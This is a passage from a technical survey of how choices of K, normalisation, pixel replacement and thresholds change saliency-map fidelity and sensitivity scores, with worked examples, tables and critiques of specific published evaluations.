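where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance.

| Pixels removed | Most relevant first, mean | The same, without the edge detector | Most relevant first, random colours, without the edge detector | Least relevant first, mean |
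|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Agreement rises with the number of steps in every column. But the highest value, 0.48, is well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. Part of that agreement comes from the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom on most images. Among the four real methods alone, agreement reaches only 0.37. Higher agreement also doesn't establish that 100 steps measure fidelity better than 20, because a test can be wrong in the same way on every image.

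The scores also conflicted within a single method. Across images, DeepSHAP's AOPC for removing the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with its AOPC for removing the least relevant pixels first. A high AOPC is good in the first test and bad in the second, so DeepSHAP tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. A likely explanation is that, for some images, the class score drops easily whichever pixels are removed.

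These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues say they illustrate what can happen and are not general. Later studies found similar problems in larger networks. For example, Walker and colleagues found that ordinary insertion and deletion ranked methods inconsistently across ImageNet photographs.

Zheng and colleagues found that the two removal orders conflicted on CIFAR-100. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into a Grad-CAM map to make six versions with a known order of quality. Removing the least relevant pixels first ranked the versions correctly, but removing the most relevant first tended to rank the noisier versions as better. Noise scatters the removed pixels over the image, and scattered black pixels probably do more damage than a single black patch.

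### How the replacement value interacts with K

For a linear model, replacing feature i's value xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best removal order therefore depends on the replacement value. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.3, and another has weight 1 and value 0.8. Replacing them with black (0) lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.8, so the first pixel should come first. Replacing them with dark grey (0.2) lowers it by 0.3 and 0.6, so the second should. At K = 1, the winning map depends on the shade of the replacement. At K = 2, both maps have removed the same two pixels and the shade can't affect the comparison.

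*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a linear model, when the deletion test replaces removed features with zero, the maps with the best score order features by weight times value, as integrated gradients from a zero reference does. It also states that if the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each of those features, the best maps order features by weight alone, as the plain gradient does.

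The proof for the noise case appears to contain a sign error. Adding noise with a mean of ½ to a feature with weight w changes the expected output by +w/2, so removing the features with the smallest weights first, not the largest, gives the lowest deletion score. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on weight alone in the noise case and on weight times value in the other case.

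The experiments used ImageNet, a ResNet50 network, more than a dozen attribution methods and 11 ways of replacing pixels, including fixed values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion changed greatly with the replacement used, while their ranking by insertion was much more stable.

That stability is weak evidence for insertion, because the two scores depend on different parts of the curve. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest normal example. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. Most of the deletion score came from a few steps, on images that were still fairly normal. A study that averages both scores over K = 0% to 100% therefore tests the network under different conditions for each.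 Insertion may rank methods consistently because any map that quickly turns a blank picture into something recognisable scores well.

The same K also alters the image more with some pixel replacements than with others. Among the existing replacements tested, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Even when every pixel had been replaced, the network often predicted a class confidently, so the curve doesn't end at a neutral point.

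Filling removed patches with a realistic reconstruction has a different weakness, which is that it can restore the evidence that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that reconstructs a missing patch of snow from its surroundings will produce more snow. The problem should be worst at small K, when most of the snow is still there to copy.

Picard and colleagues propose optimising a replacement image for each network so that the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. This image removed information with less distortion than the other replacements. But because each network has its own replacement, scores from two networks are harder to compare at the same K. Picard and colleagues also tested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, but this did not give stable rankings.

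### Retraining and fine-tuning

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses the distortion caused by large removals. It removes the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images at each level, and measures that network's accuracy. Even at 90%, the new network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on.

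The retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored, so the result partly reflects the data rather than the model the map was meant to explain. In the example with P, Q and R, a network retrained without P could rely on Q. The retrained network can also infer the class from the shape of the removed area. ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't test a single map.

F-Fidelity, the alternative that Zheng and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the original network once on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, and uses that network to test every method. It also limits the number of removed features. If the input has d features and the map selects the top s, the test removes

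min(αs, βd)

of them, chosen at random from the selected set. This is a different α from Krippendorff's. The default settings are α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. When s is 10% of the input, the test removes 5% of all the features. From s = 20% upwards it always removes 10%, drawn from a larger and larger set. In F-Fidelity, K is therefore the size of the set under test and no longer the amount of damage.

The noise-mixing experiment compared this with other evaluations at 19 levels, from 5% to 95%. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order for versions of a Grad-CAM map when the most relevant features are removed first. The published signs are reversed here so that 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity removes a random part of the selected features but doesn't fine-tune the network.

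| Evaluation | CIFAR-100, area over all levels | CIFAR-100, mean of single levels | Tiny ImageNet, area over all levels | Tiny ImageNet, mean of single levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | −0.57 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.76 | −0.63 | −0.54 |
| R-Fidelity | −0.20 | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Tiny ImageNet, plain removal ranked the six versions almost perfectly by area, but the correlation at single levels averaged only 0.42. Levels with large gaps between the curves have the most influence on the area ranking, so it can be right even when the order at other levels is wrong. A study that uses only one K may pick one of those levels.

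Plain removal was almost perfect for the film-review sentences at single levels too. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler scores for models that tolerate missing input, as many text models do.

On Boiler, a small dataset of machine sensor readings, plain removal and ROAR gave every version the same result at some levels, so those levels had no ranking to correlate.

F-Fidelity did best in these image tests, but the tests only compare a map with noisier copies of itself, and maps from different methods may differ in subtler ways. Fine-tuning also changes the network. On CIFAR-100, it lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on intact images from 50.3% to 46.9%, and heavier masking during fine-tuning reduced agreement with the original network's predictions. Fine-tuning also doesn't always prevent masking from reducing accuracy. With 10% of its input masked, a convolutional network for the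 Boiler data lost 22.5 percentage points of accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 24.3 before.

### Estimating how many features matter

Zheng and colleagues also use the F-Fidelity curve to estimate the number of important features, which would give a reason to choose a particular K. Suppose 30 of 100 features each contribute 3% of the output, and the other 70 share the remaining 10%. With a correct ranking and the default settings, selecting the top 10 removes five important features, and the output falls by 15%. Selecting the top 20 or the top 30 removes ten important features, and the output falls by 30%. Selecting the top 60 still removes ten features, but on average only five are important, so the output falls by only about 16%. The curve turns down at 30, which is the correct number of important features.

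Their theorem guarantees that the curve rises or stays level until s reaches the number of features in the most important group. It guarantees a decline only once s exceeds both that number and βd/α. With the default settings, βd/α is 20% of the input, so the method can misjudge smaller groups.

If only 10 of the 100 features matter and they contribute 9% each, selecting the top 10 gives a fall of 45.0% and selecting the top 20 gives 45.6%. The peak is at 20, twice the right number, although the curve bends sharply at 10. A smaller β would help, but it would also make every effect smaller and harder to measure.

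The theorem assumes that the map ranks the features correctly and that the fine-tuned network handles the removals well. The estimate therefore suits a map that has passed other tests. A bad map can also have a peak, and using one map's peak to set K for a comparison could favour that map.

### Comparing models with normalised AOPC

AOPC depends on the model as well as the map. In the ten-feature example, the exact map scores 0.712. For a second model in which each feature contributed 0.1, every map would score 0.5, including the exact one. Comparing 0.712 with 0.5 would suggest that the first model has the more faithful map, even though both maps are exact.

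Edin and colleagues proposed normalised AOPC in 2024 to make scores from different models comparable. For each input, it finds the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can achieve, and places the map's score between them:

(AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

In the example, the lowest possible value is 0.288 and the highest is 0.712, so map A gets 0.67 and map B gets 0.95. When all contributions are equal, the formula gives 0/0, which is reasonable because no order is better than another. Trying every order is feasible only for short inputs, so longer ones need an approximate search.

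On one input, this normalisation can't change which of two maps ranks higher, because both have the same limits. It can change the ranking when scores are averaged over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs whose limits are close together. It also doesn't determine what range of K to use. If the removals stop at 20%, both the limits and the score cover only the first 20% of the order.

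### Choosing K for each input

Setting K separately for each input avoids marking 20% of a sentence when one word decides the answer. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) does this by comparing words with their neighbours. In its experiments with a fixed K, the plain gradient and methods that perturb the input agreed best with other methods and with people. This advantage disappeared when K varied, mainly because integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input improved. The rule for choosing K therefore affects comparisons between methods, although these comparisons measure agreement rather than fidelity.

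A rule based on the map can give each map a different K, which makes fidelity scores hard to compare. Keeping every score above half the maximum selects one feature from map A and five from map B, and the outputs are 0.30 and 0.83. Map B has the higher output, but map A has more output per selected feature (0.30 against 0.17). Random sets of one and five features would give 0.10 and 0.50 on average, so map A exceeds chance by 0.20 and map B by 0.33. Which map scores better therefore depends on how the score corrects for the number of features. It would be fairer to choose K for each input by a rule that doesn't involve the competing maps, such as one based on the length of the text, and use that K for all of them.

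### Whole curves and a random control

Plotting the model's output across all values of K shows whether the ranking of saliency methods depends on K, and removing features in random order shows how much the output falls regardless of which features are removed. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) remove features in steps of 5% up to 50%, in both orders, and include random maps. They tested images, sound recordings and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) with three kinds of replacement: zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and values from an adversarial copy of the input, which has small changes designed to increase the model's error.

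The method ranked most faithful depended on how features were replaced. Zeros and interpolation gave the same top method in four of the six settings, but adversarial replacement gave a different one from both in all six. This may be partly because, in a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while an adversarial change of fixed size changes it in proportion to the weight alone. In the five sound and EEG settings, the top method under adversarial replacement was always a gradient map that doesn't multiply by the input. Under zeros, it was integrated gradients, which does multiply by the input, in three of the five. The adversarial test may therefore favour a different kind of map rather than be more neutral.

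Hsieh and colleagues also rank the methods under both removal orders and measure how well the two rankings agree, averaged over levels up to 50%. The rankings agreed most under adversarial replacement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature. They point out that agreement alone doesn't rule out bias.

They use random maps to check for bias in the replacement itself, and suspect the replacement if removing the "most relevant" features of a random map lowers accuracy more than removing the "least relevant" ones. But the first K and the last K features of a random order are both random sets of K features, so the expected difference is zero for any replacement, provided that the order is independent of the input. A large difference is therefore better evidence of noise than of bias. Their scores divide by the total fall in accuracy, which can amplify noise when that fall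 is small.

The random curve is more informative than this difference. Tomsett and colleagues subtracted the average AOPC of their 100 random orders before plotting, so a score of zero meant no better than chance. In the ten-feature example, a random set of K features has an average output of K/10. Map A is above this average up to K = 5, equals it at K = 6, and falls below it from K = 7 to K = 9. Map B stays above it from K = 1 to K = 9.

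## How normalisation and K change measured sensitivity

Sensitivity, the change in a saliency map after a slight change to the input, also depends on how researchers process the map. *DANCE* measures it as the change in the map divided by the change in the input:

‖E(x) − E(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖

where E is the processed map, x̂ is the altered input, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies this ratio by 10. The unit of the input matters too. With the same two processed maps, recording pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes the ratio 255 times larger.

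Relative maximum sensitivity divides by the length of the original map instead:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖, over inputs y within a distance r of x

Multiplying both maps by the same positive factor no longer changes the measured sensitivity, but adding the same positive constant to every score in two positive maps does, because it increases the original map's norm without changing the distance between the maps.

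Top-K overlap is the share of the K highest-scoring features that remain in the top K after the input changes. It depends only on the order of the scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used it in 2019 to show that tiny changes to an image could drastically alter its saliency map.

### Two changes to map A

Lowering feature 1's score in map A from 10 to 8 changes one raw score. After maximum-absolute scaling, feature 1 still scores 1, but the other nine scores rise by 25% because they are divided by 8 instead of 10. The top-2 map stays the same.

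Raising feature 10 from 1.8 to 2.1 barely changes the raw map, but feature 10 now scores higher than feature 2, at 2.0, and replaces it in the top-2 map. The table gives the length of each change as a percentage of the original map's length.

| Processing | Feature 1 falls from 10 to 8 | Feature 10 rises from 1.8 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| Maximum-absolute scaling | 9.1% | 2.8% |
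| Min-max scaling | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Division by the map's length | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| Top-2, values kept | 19.6% | 28.4% |
| Top-2, binary | 0% | 100% |

The first change is almost seven times as large as the second in the raw map, but only the second affects the binary map. A binary map is sensitive to small changes near the K-th place but is not affected by large changes elsewhere.

Top-K overlap therefore depends on the choice of K. When feature 10 rises to 2.1, features 2 and 10 swap second and third place, so the overlap is 100% for K = 1, 50% for K = 2 and 100% for K = 3.

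### Binary maps and the size of K

Suppose two binary maps each keep K features, and m of the features in the first map are missing from the second. The second map must then contain m features that are missing from the first. The maps differ by 1 at 2m positions, so the squared differences add up to 2m and the distance between the maps is

√(2m) = √(2K(1 − o))

where o = 1 − m/K is the top-K overlap. At a fixed overlap, quadrupling K doubles the distance. For an image of 50,176 pixels and an overlap of 70%, the distance is about 39 at K = 5% and 78 at K = 20%. The second map has twice the measured sensitivity for the same input change, even though the same share of its features survived.

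The relative version removes this effect because it divides the change by the length of the original map. A binary map with K ones has length √K, so when two such maps share a fraction o of their ones, the relative change is √(2(1 − o)). At 70% overlap, this is 0.77 for any K.

Overlap itself also needs a correction for K. If two maps rank d features at random, each feature in the first map's top K has a probability of K/d of being in the second's. Two random maps therefore overlap by 5% on average at K = 5%, and by 40% at K = 40%. One correction is

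(o − K/d) / (1 − K/d)

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical top-K sets. An overlap of 60% at K = 5% becomes 0.58, while an overlap of 70% at K = 40% becomes 0.50, so the correction reverses their order.

Random maps set a low baseline for photographs. Photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, so maps of two unrelated pictures may both highlight that area and overlap by more than K/d. Comparing maps of different images would show how much overlap comes from such habits.

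### Three attacks on saliency maps

An attack on a saliency map alters the input slightly so that the map changes but the model's prediction does not. *DANCE* tested whether decoys protect against three attacks from Ghorbani and colleagues. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k most important features. The target attack raises the scores in a chosen region, which in these tests was the bottom-right 4 × 4 pixels. The mass-centre attack moves the centre of the map.

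The k in the top-k attack is separate from the K used for normalisation. The researchers set k to 5,000 features and kept the top 20% for the binary maps. Their images had 227 × 227 pixels, so with one score per pixel, K was about 10,300. The attack could therefore push all 5,000 target features out of the top 5,000 without removing any from the binary map.

*DANCE* doesn't specify whether E in its sensitivity formula is the raw or the binary map. But the paper describes converting maps to binary as the common processing for all methods, and its supplement repeats the sensitivity test for the top 10% and top 40% of features. Changing K wouldn't affect raw maps, so the sensitivity ratio must have used truncated maps.

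The table gives the average change in sensitivity from adding decoys. Negative values mean more stable maps.

| Saliency method | Attack | K = 10% | K = 20% | K = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Top-k | −8.04 | −23.52 | −42.64 |
| Plain gradient | Mass-centre | −14.48 | −30.43 | −56.54 |
| Plain gradient | Target | −3.95 | −7.66 | −13.09 |
| Integrated gradients | Top-k | −1.58 | −3.89 | −8.37 |
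| Integrated gradients | Mass-centre | −2.98 | −6.06 | −10.28 |
| Integrated gradients | Target | −2.30 | −4.77 | −8.29 |
| SmoothGrad | Top-k | −1.34 | −2.32 | −2.81 |
| SmoothGrad | Mass-centre | −1.87 | −2.75 | −2.51 |
| SmoothGrad | Target | −1.81 | −2.81 | −3.12 |

All 27 averages favour decoys, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the direction of the result doesn't depend on K. The size of the differences does depend on K. If the overlaps had stayed the same, every difference would have doubled between K = 10% and K = 40%. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the differences grew by a factor of 3.3 to 5.3, so the overlaps must have changed as well.

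The evidence is weakest for the top-k attack. SmoothGrad's improvement has a p-value above 0.3 at every K. The plain gradient's improvement has a p-value of 0.285 at K = 10%, the setting closest to the attack's own k. At K = 20%, its printed p-value is 0.008, but this doesn't fit the printed mean and standard deviation. The other entries imply a sample of about 13 images, and with that sample size the p-value would be about 0.08.

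The individual ratios are also hard to interpret. In one example, the plain gradient scored 349 without decoys and 242 with them. Two binary maps of this size can be at most 144 apart at K = 20%, or 249 if each colour channel counts as a separate feature, so a ratio of 349 requires an input change shorter than 1. On the 0 to 255 scale that the preprocessing implies, the smallest possible change, one level in one colour value, has a length of 1. The researchers therefore probably measured the input change on a smaller scale, such as 0 to 1.

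*DANCE* also proves that, under certain conditions on the decoys, no feature's decoy-enhanced score changes by more than its original score does. This guarantee covers raw scores but not binary maps, where a smaller raw change can still move a feature into or out of the top K, as happened with feature 10 in map A.

Another limitation is that the researchers generated the attacked images with the default setup of Ghorbani and colleagues' released code. That code predates decoy-enhanced maps, so the attacks presumably targeted ordinary maps. An attack designed for the enhanced maps might change them more.

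### Shifts to neighbouring pixels

Top-K overlap treats a highlighted pixel that moves by one position the same as one that moves across the image. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that this makes saliency methods look more fragile than they are. They found that random noise could appear as damaging as a deliberate attack.

The effect of a shift on the overlap depends on the shape of the map. If the top pixels form a solid 32 × 32 block, moving it sideways by one pixel leaves an overlap of 97%, but the same shift leaves an overlap of 0% if the pixels are isolated from one another. The measure therefore favours methods with smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM, over methods with scattered ones.

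Kamath and colleagues propose counting near misses. If S and T are the sets of top-K pixels before and after the input changes, their measures are

precision = |S ∩ N(T)| / K and recall = |T ∩ N(S)| / K

where N(T) contains every pixel within w positions of a pixel in T, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Precision is thus the share of the old top pixels that have a new one nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With w = 0, both equal the ordinary overlap.

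For one attacked photograph of a flower, with K = 1,000, the overlap was 0.14 when pixels had to match exactly. Allowing shifts of one pixel raised precision to 0.37 and recall to 0.25, and allowing shifts of two pixels raised them to 0.62 and 0.40. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, allowing shifts of one pixel raised precision from near 40% to above 90% with K = 100.

Part of this increase is due to chance, because a larger neighbourhood produces more random matches. On MNIST, two sets of 100 random pixels overlap by 13% on average, but about 69% of the pixels in one set are within one position of a pixel in the other. Applying the chance correction to 40% and 90% gives 0.31 and 0.68, so most of the increase remains.

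The improvement is less clear on ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to images and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 network with one trained on inputs designed to cause mistakes:

| Training | Saliency method | Ordinary overlap | Within three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain gradient | 0.383 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 0.291 | 0.764 |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 0.715 |
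| Adversarial | Plain gradient | 0.173 | 0.725 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.557 | 0.975 |
| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 0.195 | 0.734 |

In a 224 × 224 image with K = 1,000, the value used in the paper's other ImageNet tests, a random pixel has a match within three positions about 62% of the time. For integrated gradients on the ordinary network, allowing this tolerance raises the score from 0.264 to 0.715, but the chance-corrected score is 0.25 with or without it. This correction is probably too severe, since real top pixels form clusters whose neighbourhoods cover less of the image. Even so, the rise in the uncorrected score isn't evidence of that much extra stability.

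The tolerance also changes which network looks more stable for integrated gradients. Without it, the ordinarily trained network has the higher overlap (0.264 against 0.195), but with a three-pixel tolerance the adversarially trained network scores slightly higher (0.734 against 0.715).

Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the selected pixels. A program picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, picks the highest-scoring remaining pixel, and continues until it has K. For the flower photograph, combining this with a two-pixel tolerance raised recall to 0.95. The neighbourhoods of spread-out pixels cover more of the image, so this version has an even greater need for a correction for chance matches.

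Two other results in the paper support the locality-aware measure less than they may seem to. In a survey, 70% of responses agreed with this measure and 30% with ordinary overlap. But the researchers counted a response as agreement with ordinary overlap only if the person preferred the original map to the altered one. They counted several other responses in favour of their own measure, including that the maps were different but could both be related to the image. The survey also tested how the maps looked to people, so it measured plausibility more than fidelity. In the second result, an attack aimed directly at the new measure was less effective than the original attack, so high values may partly reflect the lack of a good attack.

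Whether a small shift is harmless depends on how the map is used. Someone looking at a picture may not notice it, but a deletion test that removes individual pixels will remove different ones. In tabular data, neighbouring columns may be unrelated, so a shift from "income" to "postcode" is a real change.

### Maximum sensitivity after normalisation

Recent papers report maximum sensitivity with different processing and different tests. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives saliency methods from a two-player game on the network, uses

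max ‖ψ(φ(y)) − ψ(φ(x))‖ / ‖ψ(φ(x))‖

where ψ is a processing step that it applies to both maps before comparing them. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) also reports a normalised change, for a variant of integrated gradients on tabular data. Their settings differ from those of two papers discussed earlier:

| Source | Normalisation | Size of input change | Altered inputs |
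|---|---|---|---|
| *Playing the Network Backward* | Step ψ, then division by the original map's length | Radius 0.2 | 50 |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | Normalised change | Length 0.1, standardised features | 50 |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | Each map divided by its own length | Up to 0.02 per value | 10 |
| *Does Explainability Transfer?* | Absolute values, then min-max scaling | Small local changes | 3 |

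Measured sensitivity tends to rise with the number of altered inputs because it is a maximum over them. If the map changes followed a normal distribution, the expected maximum would be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three samples, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. Even fifty random changes may miss the one that alters the map most, so all these results are lower bounds on the true maximum.

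Martino and Tschiatschek divide each map by its length so that the score depends on the map's structure and not its scale. They then divide the difference between two maps by the length of the input change. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, random changes of up to 0.02 per value have a combined length of about 4.5. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the score can't exceed about 0.45. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a score with no such ceiling and reports 1.290 for the plain gradient on a vision transformer. Comparing 0.45 with 1.290 therefore can't show which maps are more stable.

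Averaging sensitivity over the altered inputs instead of taking the maximum can also change how methods rank. *Playing the Network Backward* compared KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of pixels, with a transformer-specific method called TIBAV on the same 200 images. TIBAV's maps were more stable on average (average sensitivity 0.512 against 0.650) but less stable in the worst case (maximum sensitivity 1.062 against 0.897).

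Settings within one method can matter as much as the choice of method. The exact version of layer-wise relevance propagation in that paper had a maximum sensitivity of 0.166, the lowest in its transformer comparison. A version tuned to highlight the object more sharply scored 0.729. The tuned version put a larger share of its relevance inside the object's outline (0.711 against 0.509) but did worse on pixel-removal tests of fidelity.

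Dividing by the map's length also matters when methods smooth their maps. Sarpong and Commey cite Yeh and colleagues' result that kernel smoothing, a weighted average of maps from nearby inputs, lowers maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't worsen infidelity. Kamath and colleagues prove a similar result for averaging over neighbouring pixels, which never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. But halving every score would also reduce that distance. If smoothing shrinks the map and its changes by the same proportion, raw sensitivity falls while relative sensitivity stays the same.

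### Inputs that the model treats as similar

Measured sensitivity can also come from an unstable model rather than an unstable saliency method. If a small change to the input greatly alters the model's output, a faithful map should probably change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares maps only for inputs that are close to the original and receive a similar score for the predicted class. Its measure is the average Euclidean distance between the original map and the maps of those inputs.

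Random noise was a poor source of similar inputs. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the altered images with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. The similar inputs instead came from an image generator trained separately for each original input. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

In their main test, Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, the networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An existing sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for the more accurate network but fourth for the less accurate one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets. Kiourti and colleagues took this as evidence that it measures a method's stability separately from the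 model's quality.

Differences in scale could also explain the consistent order. The published definition compares maps by Euclidean distance without normalising them. If one method's scores are always ten times as large as another's, it will tend to rank as less stable on every network, however well the network was trained. We would therefore expect a consistent order even if the measure mostly reflected the scale of each method's scores.

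The examples also used a loose definition of similar outputs, in which the class score, before conversion to a probability, could differ by up to 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by 148.

Scale could also affect the trade-off the researchers suggest between stability and fidelity. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had low stability but high fidelity, while SmoothGrad ranked second for stability and had the lowest fidelity. Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes their stability measure but not their fidelity score, which is a correlation over subsets of fixed size. SmoothGrad's averaging can make the values in its maps smaller. Repeating the comparison with every map divided by its length would show how much of the trade-off comes from scale.

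## Thresholds when a map is compared with a known region

Another way to score a saliency map is to compare it with a region that someone has already marked in the input, such as the outline of an object. The evaluator applies a threshold to the map and compares the kept features, S, with the features in the marked region, G. Three scores are common:

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

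intersection over union (IoU) = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Precision is the share of kept features that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region's features that are kept. IoU divides the number of kept features inside the region by the number of features that are kept, in the region, or both, so it penalises both missed and extra features.

The threshold can decide which map scores higher. Suppose the region in the ten-feature example consists of features 1 and 2, which contribute most, and both maps are min-max scaled:

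| Threshold | Features kept, A / B | Precision, A / B | Recall, A / B | IoU, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 / 8 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 / 8 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 / 5 | 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 1 / 3 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1 / 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.33 |

Map A has the higher IoU at four of the five thresholds, and map B has the higher IoU at 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.2 halves map A's IoU because it excludes feature 2, which has a scaled score of 0.167.

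These scores measure fidelity only if the region contains exactly the features the model uses. If a person outlined the object, the scores measure plausibility, since the model may rely on the background.

### A network whose features are known

A network trained on artificial images may not use the features the designers intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, its accuracy was 100% for the edge objects but 50% for the central ones, the same as guessing. A training set of two images is an extreme case, but the result shows that a map could get a lower score for correctly leaving out the central object.

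In AttributionLab, they therefore set the weights of the colour-counting network by hand. Its basic unit is

I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

which is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the unit for "greater than N" from the unit for "greater than N − 1" gives a detector for the number N alone. A colour detector adds up three of these, for the red, green and blue values, and subtracts 2, so it responds only if all three match. Later layers count the detections, and the final step turns the counts into class probabilities. Each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background. The true map is 1 for pixels of the most common colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours, and 0 for the background.

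Zhang and colleagues didn't apply a threshold to the maps. They used weighted versions of precision and recall, where aⱼ is the map's score for pixel j and gⱼ is the true value:

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Multiplying a map by 10 leaves this precision unchanged but multiplies the recall by 10. Some methods returned scores far above 1, which could have pushed recall above 1. The researchers therefore rescaled every map to between −1 and 1, scaling positive and negative scores separately.

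After this rescaling, recall depends heavily on the single highest score. Suppose a map marks exactly the right 100 pixels, with a score of 10 for one and 1 for the rest. Dividing by 10 reduces the other 99 to 0.1, so recall is 0.11 even though precision is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.20. Uneven scores are an error in this network, because every coloured pixel matters equally, but one high-scoring pixel shouldn't lower a map's F1 this much.

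A method failed the test if its F1 was below 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference but passed with the true background colour, which looks almost black. LIME, which estimates the effect of hiding whole patches of an image, failed with one way of choosing the patches and passed with two others, one of which would have failed with a pass mark of 0.6. DeepSHAP passed only when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores.

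Grad-CAM and two other methods that produce smooth maps passed the test for positive evidence. The researchers compared these maps with a blurred version of the true map, to be fair to methods that can't show fine detail, so the results depend on the blurring as well as on the maps.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether perturbation scores ranked the methods in the same order as F1. To imitate how a trained network behaves on unnatural inputs, they gave the network extra channels that send arbitrary signals when a pixel has an unfamiliar colour. The published rank correlations with F1 are 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. Calculating them from the printed rankings of the eight methods gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, so the agreement was poor by either set of figures.

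Without the arbitrary signals, the published correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. This supports the researchers' view that unnatural inputs make perturbation scores unreliable. But some disagreement would remain even with natural inputs, because insertion depends only on the order of the pixels, while the researchers' F1 depends on the sizes of the pixels' scores.

### Agreement with human annotation

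In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) used precision (which they call "saliency coverage"), recall ("ground truth coverage") and IoU to sort large numbers of predictions by how closely the map matched a person's annotation. A correct prediction with a low score might show that the model relies on context, such as the tracks around a locomotive. They state that any errors in the saliency method carry over into their scores, so this interpretation is reliable only if the map is faithful.

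One study compared seven saliency methods on ImageNet photographs of vehicles, using several thresholds: the mean, one and two standard deviations above it, and the top 5% to 75% of features. It also tested keeping as many features as the annotated box contained. As the thresholds became stricter, precision rose while recall and IoU fell.

The fall in recall is automatic, since a smaller part of the same map can't cover more of the region, but IoU didn't have to fall. The table shows what would happen if the region covered 20% of the image, both for a perfect map, which ranks every pixel inside the region above every pixel outside it, and for a random map.

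| Features kept | Precision, perfect map | Recall, perfect map | IoU, perfect map | IoU, random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Top 25% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Top 75% | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

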